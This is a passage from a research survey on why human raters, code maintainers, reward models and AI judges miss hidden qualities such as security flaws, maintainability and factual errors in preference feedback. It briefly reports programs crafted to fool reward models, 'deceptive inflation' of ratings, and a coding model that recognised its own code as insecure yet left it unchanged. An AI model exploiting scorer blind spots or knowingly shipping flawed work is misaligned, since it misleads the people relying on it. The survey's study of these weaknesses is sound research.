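Suppose that, in preference feedback, a rater who notices a flaw always picks the secure program and a rater who misses it picks at random. If raters noticed flaws as often as the uninstructed reviewers did (12%), the secure program would win 56% of the time, for a score gap of 0.24. If they noticed flaws as often as the reviewers who received only the security instruction (54%), it would win 77% of the time, for a gap of 1.20. Adding that one-sentence instruction would therefore make the training signal five times as strong.

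That calculation applies a result from a different task. A reviewer looks for faults in one program, while a rater compares two and may notice a flaw only because the other program does the same thing differently. Every participant also saw the same flawed code, so the experiment cannot show how many false alarms the instruction would cause in safe code. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 left before the end, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious than the average contractor.

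Developers may not realise how much their attention to security depends on being prompted. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) first asked 182 practitioners what kinds of issue they looked for when reviewing code, and only 9 mentioned security. Once the survey had raised the subject, 111 said they always considered it. Some of the 111 may always consider security without thinking to list it, but the uninstructed reviewers' results suggest that many do not.

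### Passwords in plain text

Naiakshina and colleagues found much the same thing among programmers. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), a qualitative study, began with 20 computer science students who had to write code to store users' passwords.

The follow-up, *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, compared 20 students whose task description did not mention security with 20 who were asked for a secure solution. Only 2 of the unprompted students attempted one, against 14 of the prompted students. But according to Braz and colleagues, only 12 of the prompted students achieved some level of security, and none of the unprompted students stored the passwords securely.

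When asked, the students who had not been told to store passwords securely said they would have done so in a commercial product. If so, their choice was reasonable, because a program written for an experiment has no real users to protect. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues therefore studied freelance developers in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019). *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), a later study of password storage, summarises their finding that even developers who believed they were coding for a company seldom stored passwords securely without prompting. The freelancers also had a wider range of misconceptions about secure storage than the students.

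The 2021 study also reports that developers whose storage was insecure thought they were following best practice. A reminder to think about security will not help someone who believes they have already dealt with it.

Reviewing code is more like rating than writing code is, because a rater only has to recognise the secure version and a writer has to produce it. The password studies are therefore better evidence of what programmers think of unprompted than of how often a rater would choose the wrong program.

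### Attention or expertise

Raters in CodePrefBench and the review experiment seem to have missed security problems for different reasons. The reviewers did far better once someone asked them to look for security flaws, which suggests that they hadn't been paying attention to security before. The developers in CodePrefBench already knew that security was the question and spent nine minutes on each pair, but they still saw no difference in three-quarters of the pairs, which suggests that they lacked expertise.

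Much of the conflict disappears if we compare similar groups. The CodePrefBench developers correspond to the reviewers who had received the security instruction, and those reviewers still missed 46% of the flaws. The uninstructed reviewers, who missed 88%, are closer to ordinary raters. Inattention and lack of knowledge can both cause reviewers to miss flaws, but the effect of lack of knowledge shows up only after an instruction has corrected the inattention.

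The majority vote also makes the CodePrefBench developers look less perceptive than they were individually. If one of the three noticed a flaw and the other two saw no difference, the verdict was a tie. If each developer independently noticed a third of the flaws, at least two of the three would notice the same flaw in 7 cases out of 27, or 26%, which is the share of security pairs on which the panels picked a side. A third is still well below the reviewers' 54%, but the difference could easily come from the choice of flaws, since MD5 is notorious and the 207 pairs covered a much wider range.

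Majority voting is a common way to clean up noisy labels, and it works when most raters are right. When only a minority of raters can see a flaw, majority voting discards their correct labels. A company that wanted its preference data to reflect security would do better to record any specific vulnerability that even one rater finds and have somebody check it.

Telling raters to look for security takes little effort, and these experiments suggest it should come first. Raters would still miss perhaps half of even the fairly well-known flaws, and a larger share of the obscure ones. None of these experiments tested foresight, the third possible cause, because nobody asked participants who had found a flaw how much harm they expected it to do.

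### Differences that raters can see

Two newer studies of people judging code help show where the problem occurs, though neither measured security. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) set up a website where users send a request to two anonymous models, run both programs and vote for the better one. They argue that people often misjudge whether code is correct unless they run it. In their example, two web galleries look equally plausible as code, but one is plainly better on the screen.

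Running the programs makes visible functionality easier to judge, but it helps much less with the login functions, which behave identically until somebody types in an attack. BigCodeArena users can interact with a running program and edit its code, so they could try an attack if they thought of it. They can also rate particular aspects, such as correctness, efficiency and maintainability, but Zhuo and colleagues don't list security among their examples. Better tools for running code may therefore widen the difference between 1.73 and 0.39 by improving raters' judgments of what they could already see.

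In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) showed 73 software experts pairs of Python programs and told them how the two programs differed, for example that one had minimal comments and the other extensive ones. The experts therefore did not have to notice the difference themselves. The programs in each of the 2,944 pairs differed in commenting, modularity (how far the code is divided into separate functions), readability or computational complexity. Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale, from a strong preference for one program to a strong preference for the other.

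The experts disagreed by 1.74 points on average, while two people picking at random from the six-point scale would differ by about 1.94. For commenting, the average disagreement was 1.93, so one expert's rating was almost no help in predicting another's. Liu and colleagues also found frequent disagreement when they asked developers simply which of two programs they would use. The three answers were free of conflict on only 145 of 309 pairs.

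Comments and modularity are supposed to make programs easier to maintain. If raters don't consistently favor modular programs, informed people may simply want different things, in which case there is nothing to correct. But someone who is told that a program is more modular hasn't had the experience of changing it two years later. Mokhova and colleagues' experts drew on their working experience, so their preferences were closer to informed ones than a casual user's would be, but they never had to maintain these particular programs. Their disagreement shows that raters can see a difference between programs without seeing its consequences.

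### Confident prose and factual errors

A false statement is the nearest equivalent of a security flaw in written answers. It reads just like a true one to anybody who doesn't know the subject or look it up. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how much such errors affect raters' scores. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. Another group marked whether each answer contained any of ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer a reasonable request.

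Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicted the overall score from the errors. Each weight is the expected drop in score when that type of error is present. Refusal had a much larger weight than factual errors or misrepresentations of the request. Refusals are easier to notice than false statements, which take effort to check, and the people marking errors agreed much more about refusals.

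The low weight on factual errors may be partly an artefact of unreliable labels. The crowdworkers who labelled the errors missed most of them, and a regression that uses unreliable labels tends to understate the errors' effect. The raters may have penalised the false statements they noticed quite severely.

A second experiment examined what makes people miss them. Hosking and colleagues had models answer in different styles, using a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. As an approximation to the truth, Hosking and colleagues checked a sample of the answers carefully themselves. Leaving out refusals, the proportions of answers marked as containing a factual error were:

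| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Expert check |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found fewer errors than the experts in every style, and the gap widened as the writing became more confident. They marked cautious answers as wrong about three times as often as assertive ones, whereas the experts found errors in cautious answers half as often as in assertive ones. Raters who cannot see security flaws, as in CodePrefBench, give security no weight. Mistaking confidence for accuracy is worse because it may lead raters to favour the less accurate answer. This mistake resembles the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe.

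The expert figures call for some caution because the experts were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were looking for, and they checked only about 60 answers in each style. With so few answers, the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer statements that could be wrong. But the difference between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the experts' 24.6% is much too large for these problems to explain.

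Lack of time probably contributed. The crowdworkers received £0.60 for checking two answers for errors, and their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that they typically finished in less than three minutes, which is too short to verify many facts. The CodePrefBench developers had three times as long and still missed most of the security flaws, so more time might help raters check facts, which anyone can look up, more than it helps them check code.

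Asking raters about one quality at a time does not fully separate it from the others either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different request. Crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though they were supposed to judge the facts regardless of the request. A poor first impression seems to have affected their judgment of an unrelated quality. Similarly, a good first impression could lead raters to judge a program as more secure because it runs smoothly and looks tidy.

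## Reviews by people who maintain the code

Maintainers of open-source projects decide which proposed changes to merge, and they or their colleagues later have to repair and extend that code. Because they have experienced consequences that most raters have to imagine, their judgments should be the most likely to give weight to maintainability.

### Four maintainers and 296 changes

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, published a study of such judgments in March 2026. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 attempted tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that the best systems have since nearly solved. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 of the resulting code changes to three projects: scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, which generates documentation; and pytest, a testing tool. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests.

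METR did not tell the maintainers where any change came from. They reviewed each change as they would in their own work, then either approved it or asked for revisions and gave their main reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models because nobody had instructed the models to write good tests.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes for the same benchmark's tasks, all of which the projects had originally merged. The maintainers approved about 68% of these. They rated the average human change as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections probably concerned final details. METR treats 68% as the realistic maximum and divides every approval rate by it. If maintainers approve 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted score is 50%.

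On average, the models' pass rate on the tests was 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted approval rate and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted rate. Together, these gaps imply that about 57.6% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged 22.7%, or 33.4% after the adjustment. Maintainers approved about 39% of the models' changes that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human changes.

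### How firm the gap is

The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so the largest figure may partly reflect one person's standards.

The baseline is also uncertain. With only 47 human changes, the true approval rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have recognised human changes that were already part of their project. If that made them more lenient, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

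METR counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. OpenAI has pointed out that tests taken from merged changes can be too strict, because the test writers wanted to check one particular solution. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes for METR, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid solution for only one task, and correcting for this made little difference.

The reviews also differed from ordinary code review. The issues were old, and the maintainers had no continuous integration, the automatic system that normally runs tests and style checks on every change. The models had one attempt each, whereas people usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

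### Why maintainers rejected working code

Some rejections were not about latent qualities. Many of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem even though they passed the tests, as the technology news site The Decoder stressed in its report on the study. Other changes broke unrelated code. The rejections most directly related to maintainability were for code quality, such as verbose code or code that did not follow the project's conventions.

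The mix of reasons for rejection varied between models. METR found that approvals increased little from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the later Claude Opus 4, but many of the failures were now due only to poor code quality rather than failed tests. A developer who looked only at test results would have seen a large improvement between those two models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, while GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

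*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes another benchmark, with 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers designed for Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. One task requires a function called LOG_WARNING, through which a program should send all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream, the channel programs use for error messages. The maintainer objected because they wanted the whole warning to go through the function.

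Both versions print the same text, so no rater could tell them apart by running them. The difference would matter only if somebody later changed LOG_WARNING, for example to write to a file, because half of each long warning would go to the wrong place. That may never happen, but the maintainer still made fixing it a condition for merging.

In FrontierCode, a change that fails any such condition, or "blocker", scores zero however good the rest is, whereas a visible advantage can make up for a failure in the two-term score for the login functions. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the same rule for the newer version. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores of the models tested, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition has a commercial interest in showing that older benchmarks miss something, though its results agree with METR's.

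In both projects, some experts gave real weight to maintainability when they judged code. The projects don't establish whether that weight was right, because nobody later modified the rejected code and measured the trouble it caused. METR's categories also did not list security separately, so the study offers little evidence about whether maintainers notice vulnerabilities.

### What projects actually merge

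Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, so its benefits are mostly latent. Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, examined 438 refactoring changes that five coding agents proposed to fairly popular GitHub projects. The projects' maintainers merged 322 of them, or 73.5%.

Almukhtar and colleagues used a machine-learning tool to estimate whether each step of these changes had improved the code. It detected better maintainability in 14.9% of the steps it could analyse and better modularity in 9.5%. Many of the rest were small edits, such as renaming a variable, which may help too little for the tool to detect. Projects accepted most of the changes even though the tool seldom found the benefits that refactoring is supposed to bring.

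Almukhtar and colleagues also ran two static analysers on the code before and after each change. Pylint, which checks general code quality, gave usable results for 239 of the merged changes and found new problems in 129 of them. Most of the new problems were minor, such as overlong lines, and 73 of the 129 changes also removed old ones. Bandit, which looks for security faults, found new problems in 27 merged changes. In a spot-check, they found cases where a project had merged such a change with no visible security check or discussion.

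Those 27 changes did not necessarily make the software less secure. One of Bandit's most frequent new warnings was for starting another program without the shell, as the secure version did in CodePrefBench's process-lookup example. An agent that replaces a dangerous shell call with this safer method can therefore remove one warning and add another. Moving a function to a different file can also move its warning there. Almukhtar and colleagues describe the findings as mainly risky habits, not severe vulnerabilities.

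The lack of discussion is more informative than the count. It fits the experimental finding that reviewers rarely notice security flaws unless asked to look for them. However, a reviewer may have considered a warning and dismissed it without writing anything down.

A merge is also weaker evidence of approval than a review in METR's study. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that small teams often have one person handle all their agents' changes, and that person may be the one who requested them. Projects merged 262 of 321 changes from OpenAI's Codex but only 60 of 117 from the other four agents, so the overall merge rate of 73.5% mostly describes one product. Merge records also don't cover later repairs or long-term growth in code complexity.

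Real-world rejections are just as hard to interpret. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected 1,786 changes that maintainers had labelled as "slop", meaning worthless AI output. In 439 cases the maintainer gave no reason, and in 117 the only reason was that the change looked AI-generated. Maintainers called 64 changes incorrect fixes and suspected malicious code in 3. Half of the changes that projects closed without merging were closed within about six hours. A reward model trained on these decisions might learn to recognise the style of AI-written code better than its faults.

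### What reviewers say they want

Reviewers describe themselves as much more demanding about risky code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 people with experience of code review whether they would accept a change that had passed its automatic checks without asking for more explanation. The table gives the percentage who answered "likely" or "very likely":

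| Type of change | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Hardly any respondents considered passing checks enough for security-sensitive code, whoever wrote it. In optional comments, some wanted extra evidence for risky changes: a threat model (an account of who might attack the code and how), performance measurements, a plan for undoing the change, or approval from the person responsible for that part of the system. Others asked for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. One proposed that a specialist review every AI-written change to logins, permissions or secrets.

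*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers from what appears to be the same survey, since the two samples match in every detail. The survey asked respondents what they would do if they ran out of time to verify part of a change that was probably fine. For human-written changes, 19.4% would block approval until they had resolved the doubt, compared with 43.9% for AI-written changes. Respondents also relied less on tests when the author was an AI. The proportion who most often approved a change because tests covered the risky behaviour fell from 41.0% to 23.8%, while the proportion who wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves rose from 28.5% to 55.2%.

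All of this is self-reported, and people may review less carefully than they say. Only 19.7% of respondents said they would probably accept an AI-written refactoring without more explanation, yet projects merged 73.5% of the refactorings that Almukhtar and colleagues studied. Both figures can be accurate if reviewers usually ask for an explanation and get a good one, but that is hard to reconcile with merges that have no recorded discussion.

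The order of the questions may also have exaggerated respondents' caution towards AI. Each question about human-written changes came immediately before the matching one about AI-written changes, which encouraged respondents to contrast the two. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling code as human-written or AI-written had no statistically supported effect on whether they accepted it, but more complex code made them more likely to accept incorrect revisions.

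Almost all respondents were cautious when a question specified security-sensitive code, but few raised security themselves. Of the 158 who explained in their own words why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 15 mentioned security, safety or compliance, while 43 mentioned unnecessary complexity or maintainability and 64 mentioned missing knowledge of the project.

Reviewers may also pay less attention to the design of AI-written code because they are more concerned about whether it works. When respondents ranked eight review activities by the time they spent on them, running the code ranked higher for AI-written changes, and considering design and maintainability ranked lower. The rankings are relative, so they don't show that anyone spends less time on design.

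### Expertise, context, time and living with the code

A maintainer reviewing a change has more expertise than most raters, knows the project, can take longer, and normally has to maintain the result. These advantages usually occur together, and METR's study did not vary them separately. It had no comparison group of outside programmers, hurried reviewers or ordinary chatbot users judging the same changes.

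Unlike raters who choose between two answers, METR's maintainers judged each change against their project's standard, could reject every attempt at a task, and had to state a reason. These differences may partly explain why they gave more weight to code quality.

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, ran an experiment much closer to preference rating. They showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals two AI-written repairs for each of four real vulnerabilities and asked which was better. Participants had no stake in the projects and at most 75 minutes for all four pairs. Apart from correctness, they favoured repairs that made clear how they fixed the vulnerability, preserved existing functions and looked easy to install.

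After each choice, Iannone and colleagues falsely told participants that a person had written one of the repairs. Some participants switched to that repair, although the code had not changed. This is a good reason to hide who wrote the code, as METR did. But 14 professionals are too few for a firm estimate of what expertise adds, and none of the participants had a maintainer's knowledge of the project.

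A smaller study by METR (2025) provides a little evidence on context. The researchers reviewed an agent's work on 18 tasks themselves and also found that working code was often unusable as it stood, because of weak tests, formatting or general quality. Outsiders can evidently see some of these faults. However, the tasks were much larger than those in the 2026 study, so comparing the two does not show how much more a maintainer sees.

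None of these studies compares short reviews with long ones. METR recorded how long each review took, but did not assign different time limits, and a maintainer may spend longer on a change because it looks bad.

METR's design largely removed only one of the advantages maintainers have as reviewers, which is that they have to live with the code they approve. Their approvals were hypothetical, and the changes went into a private copy that they would never have to repair. They still rejected working code for its quality. Reviewers can therefore value maintainability without a personal stake in a particular change, although these reviewers may have learned to value it by looking after the same project for years. A company that wanted such judgments in its preference data could hire maintainers to review code they will never have to maintain.

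## What reward models and AI judges score

A company that hires maintainers can afford to have them judge only a small fraction of a model's outputs. Automated scorers have to score the rest. Some are reward models, and others are AI judges, which are general language models prompted to compare two outputs. A scorer that learned from raters could reproduce their blind spots or add new ones. It could also correct some of the raters' blind spots, because its training text contains far more about security than most raters have read.

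### Recognising the secure program

Liu and colleagues had both language models and developers judge the CodePrefBench pairs. When the prompt named security as the criterion, five of the models, all from 2024, picked the secure program more than 97% of the time. Mistral Large 2 reached 99.5%, compared with 59.7% for the panels of developers. On correctness, the developers did much better than the best model, which scored 68.9%. Correctness was probably harder for those models because finding a bug often means working out what a program will do with a particular input, while a security risk such as a call to the shell can be recognized from the text.

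Some models did badly on security for the same reason the developers did. Gemma 2 9B rated about 95% of the pairs equal, though it never chose the insecure program in the others.

The scores measure agreement with the static analyser that supplied the labels. The security pairs came from the CyberSecEval benchmark, and *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's detector finds 79% of the flaws that people had labelled by hand. Some of the "secure" programs may therefore still be vulnerable, and a language model may miss the same flaws as the analyser.

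Even a very small model can learn to recognise insecure code. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes a fine-tuned judge with 0.6 billion parameters that was right about 95.5% of the time on one dataset of vulnerable and safe code, compared with 50.2% for CodeQL, a static analyser.

### Taking the criterion away

In ordinary preference training, nobody tells the scorer to look for security. Liu and colleagues tested what difference this makes with two preference models of their own, which they had trained on examples of code before and after an improvement. The table gives their accuracy on the security pairs with three versions of the prompt:

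| Criterion in the prompt | 12-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 95.2% | 91.8% |
| A general one | 92.3% | 91.8% |
| None | 82.6% | 73.9% |

Without a criterion, both models chose the insecure program more than three times as often as they did with one, but the larger model's accuracy on correctness rose slightly, from 63.0% to 64.8%.

The models may have done worse with a blank criterion because it was unfamiliar, since every example in their training had named one. Or they could recognise security but gave it less weight unless the prompt asked for it. The first explanation fits better, because the general criterion lowered the larger model's score by only three points and did not lower the smaller model's.

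A scorer can detect a quality perfectly and still give it almost no weight. For example, a reward model might add 0.1 points for a secure program and 0.4 for a tidy one. If two programs differ only in security, it always scores the secure one higher, so it would get 100% accuracy on a benchmark made of such pairs. But if the insecure program is tidier, it always scores that one higher instead. In most of CodePrefBench's security pairs, the programs differ only in security, because the secure program is a repaired version of the insecure one.

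Accuracy depends only on which program scores higher, but RLHF also depends on the size of the gap. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of one output over another by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Let β be 0.1, and suppose the starting model writes both versions equally often:

- If the versions differ only in security, the gap is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7, and the secure version's share goes from 50% to 73%.
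- If the insecure version is also tidier, it leads by 0.3, the odds move in its favour by a factor of about 20, and the secure version's share falls to 5%.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of outputs identically and still produce different models when used for training.

Models that write code can also recognise a flaw without fixing it. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that they can identify vulnerabilities in programs they wrote themselves. One model left its insecure code unchanged and added a comment that it was "HIGHLY insecure in a real application".

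### Reward models trained on five criteria

Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, tested 45 existing reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight programming languages. The pairs cover five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. Many pairs are versions of a GitHub file from before and after a change that the project merged and did not revert, and the later version counts as better. Paul and colleagues used several language models to filter out changes that had more than one purpose.

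They also trained their own reward models on more than 350,000 pairs covering the same criteria. The table compares three existing reward models with two versions of their 8-billion-parameter model:

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 57.9% | 40.5% | 46.4% | 49.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 64.6% | 71.6% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
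| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| Themis 8B, correctness pairs only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
| Themis 8B, all five criteria | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that existing reward models are largely unusable for anything beyond correctness. That is fair for AceCodeRM-32B, which did no better than chance on security and maintainability. Its training on the results of tests that don't cover those qualities is not enough to explain this, because CodeScaler-8B also learned from test results and reached 73.3% on security. Athene-RM-70B, the best of the existing models on average, scored the more secure program higher in nearly four pairs out of five. This is some reason to doubt that reward models simply miss whatever raters miss.

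The two versions of the Themis model are more informative because they differ only in their training pairs. The version trained only on correctness pairs still scored 75.6% on security, but only 62.3% on maintainability. Paul and colleagues say such transfer happens because improvements in other qualities often come with functional changes, which makes the qualities complements in the economists' sense. Training on all five criteria raised accuracy by 18 points on security, 24 points on maintainability, and slightly on correctness. Some of the gain may come from the larger number of examples.

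Another version, trained and tested without a criterion in its prompts, still scored 91.9% on security and 82.1% on maintainability. A scorer can therefore work without the criterion if its training pairs cover the quality. This again suggests that the blank prompt in Liu and colleagues' test was a problem mainly because it was unfamiliar. The result also counts against Wang and Huang's argument that a reward model with a single score covers only one quality.

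None of this shows how much weight the Themis models give to security when it conflicts with another quality. Each change had a single purpose, so the pairs rarely contain a secure but clumsy program next to an insecure but polished one. The maintainability labels record a developer's belief that a change was an improvement, but nobody measured whether the code became easier to repair. The Themis models also have an advantage over their competitors because their training pairs were collected in much the same way as the test pairs, although from different projects and earlier dates.

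Paul and colleagues did include one test of misleading appearances, using correct and incorrect programs with changes meant to fool a judge. Athene-RM-70B fell to 52–54% on these, depending on the programming language, and the 8-billion-parameter Themis model fell to 72–75%. The programs differ from those in the main benchmark and may be harder for other reasons. Still, a scorer that such changes can fool is a poor training target, because a model may learn the same tricks during training.

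### Estimating the weights

Researchers can estimate a scorer's weights with a regression that predicts its scores from features of each answer, much as Hosking and colleagues did with human ratings. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) did this for a small reward model before and after it trained on 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. Before training, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with otherwise similar features. After training, it scored 2.09 points higher. Raters' choices can evidently lead a model to weight a quality heavily if the data collection is designed around that quality. Eloquence still added 0.81 points, although it was not a goal of the collection.

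The trained reward model disagreed with the raters on 26% of the pairs. The raters may have been wrong about some of these. A separate language model agreed with the raters on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with them both times. The low agreement could also reflect a bias that the two models shared and the raters lacked.

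*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights of 13 automated judges with those of developers. The judges included general models such as GPT-5, models specialised in judging, and two reward models. Each judged about 500 pairs of outputs, from which a developer had already picked one, in each of three settings: completing code in an editor, editing code on instruction, and chatting about code.

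The best judge in each setting agreed with the developer between 56% and 68% of the time, or 6 to 18 percentage points above chance. These figures exclude the many pairs where the judge changed its verdict when the two outputs swapped places. Atla Selene 1 Mini, one of the specialised judges, gave a usable verdict that stayed the same after the swap on only about 30% of the chat pairs.

Human annotators judged 30 of the same pairs in each setting. Their majority vote matched the developer's choice 67% to 83% of the time, 12 to 23 points above the best judge. But 30 pairs is a small sample. In chat the vote matched on 21 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 83%, which includes the best judge's 57.6%.

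To find out where the judges and developers diverged, Mittal and colleagues drew up a list of ways in which the outputs differed, using a language model's comparisons and the written reasons of three engineers. Another model marked which output was better on each point, and a regression then estimated how much each point influenced the developers and each judge. The main differences were:

- In code completion, judges gave too much weight to whether the code did what was wanted, and too little to whether it was explicit and clear.
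- In edits, most of the judges that differed detectably from developers on clarity gave it too little weight.
- In chat, judges gave too much weight to explanations of the code, and too little to details specific to the user's problem.

In one completion task, the code had to count, for each day, how many consecutive days up to that day had a stock price no higher than that day's. One output handled every day in the same loop, while the other set the first day's answer before the loop. The developer chose the output that set the first day's answer separately, but five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts chose the one that used the loop for every day. Across all the completions, a difference in function shifted GPT-5's odds of choosing an output about 1.8 times as much as it shifted the developers' odds.

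Clarity is one of the few signs of maintainability that a reader can see at once. A judge that gives it less weight than developers do would make preference feedback even more likely to miss maintainability. Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity depends on things a judge doesn't see, such as a team's conventions, and that judges rely instead on what they can check in the code they are given.

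For error handling in completions and edits, however, no judge's weight differed detectably from the developers' weight. If developers undervalue robustness, these judges may undervalue it to a similar degree, although 500 examples are too few to detect small differences. Security was not on the list.

### When disagreement is not a mistake

Agreement with developers is an imperfect standard for latent qualities, because a judge loses marks for detecting something the developer missed. In one edit from Mittal and colleagues, the developer chose the version with more comments and less error handling, while the judge chose the more robust one, which counts as an error by the judge. The judge may have been wrong if the developer wanted a quick script, but the developer may also have overlooked a failure that would appear later.

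If raters noticed security flaws only as often as Braz and colleagues' uninstructed reviewers did, a judge that always chose the secure program would agree with the raters on just 56% of the pairs that differ only in security, barely better than chance. A developer who then fine-tuned the judge to agree more closely with raters could improve its score on these pairs only by teaching it the raters' random guesses.

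An independent measurement, such as whether an attack succeeds or a repair fails, is a better standard for hidden qualities than the developer's choice. That choice is still the best evidence of clarity and of how much explanation a user wants.

### Scorers that see the program run

Zhuo and colleagues used about 4,700 votes from BigCodeArena to build BigCodeReward, which tests how well AI judges predict users' choices. Fifteen models judged the programs twice, first from the code alone and then with the results of running it, such as text logs and screenshots. The models could declare a tie.

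Thirteen of the fifteen models agreed with users more often when they had the results. Agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8% for GPT-4o and from 58.7% to 66.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate judge. Qwen's accuracy on programs that draw diagrams rose from 56.4% to 76.5%, which makes sense because a diagram is much easier to judge by sight than from its code. The other two models got worse. InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, apparently because it could not use the additional material reliably.

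The users had also seen the programs run before they voted, so the results gave the judges the evidence that the users had relied on. That evidence helps a scorer predict judgments of visible behaviour, but it doesn't necessarily help it judge hidden qualities such as security. A judge trained to match these votes might even learn to rely more on the screenshot and less on the code, but BigCodeReward has no independent measure of security that would reveal this.

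The judges saw only the first screen of each program. Zhuo and colleagues propose replacing them with agents that can click and type. Such agents could also try attacks if a developer told them to.

### Length as a substitute for quality

Length is the classic example of a visible feature that a reward model can use in place of quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so preferring longer answers isn't always a mistake. The preference becomes a bias when extra words change the score without making the answer more useful.

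Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, separated length from correctness using school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words), and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that scores only correctness should prefer each correct version to the incorrect answer equally often.

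All five reward models tested failed, either by favoring long answers or by favoring short ones. The oldest, based on a model called DeBERTa, could not tell correct from incorrect answers of ordinary length, yet it usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was padded. It was rewarding length, so it would have appeared to judge mathematics well on a benchmark where the correct answers were longer. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and as a result these models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

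Confidence has a similar effect. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer beginning with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with this phrase, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment also missed more errors in confident answers, so this bias may come from people.

Other biases seem to be stronger in the scorers than in people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the two on answers altered to be vaguer, more flattering or heavier in jargon. AI judges favoured the flattering versions about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time. For vagueness and jargon, the mismatch between reward models and people exceeded 50%. If scorers exaggerate raters' bias towards such features, even a small bias in the original data could considerably affect training.

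A developer can subtract points for length, but this leaves the other visible features in place. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with such a penalty. Its answers became shorter but more overconfident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. When the model was trained without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed close to those of the starting model, so the penalty caused the shift. They also examined 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved to another feature.

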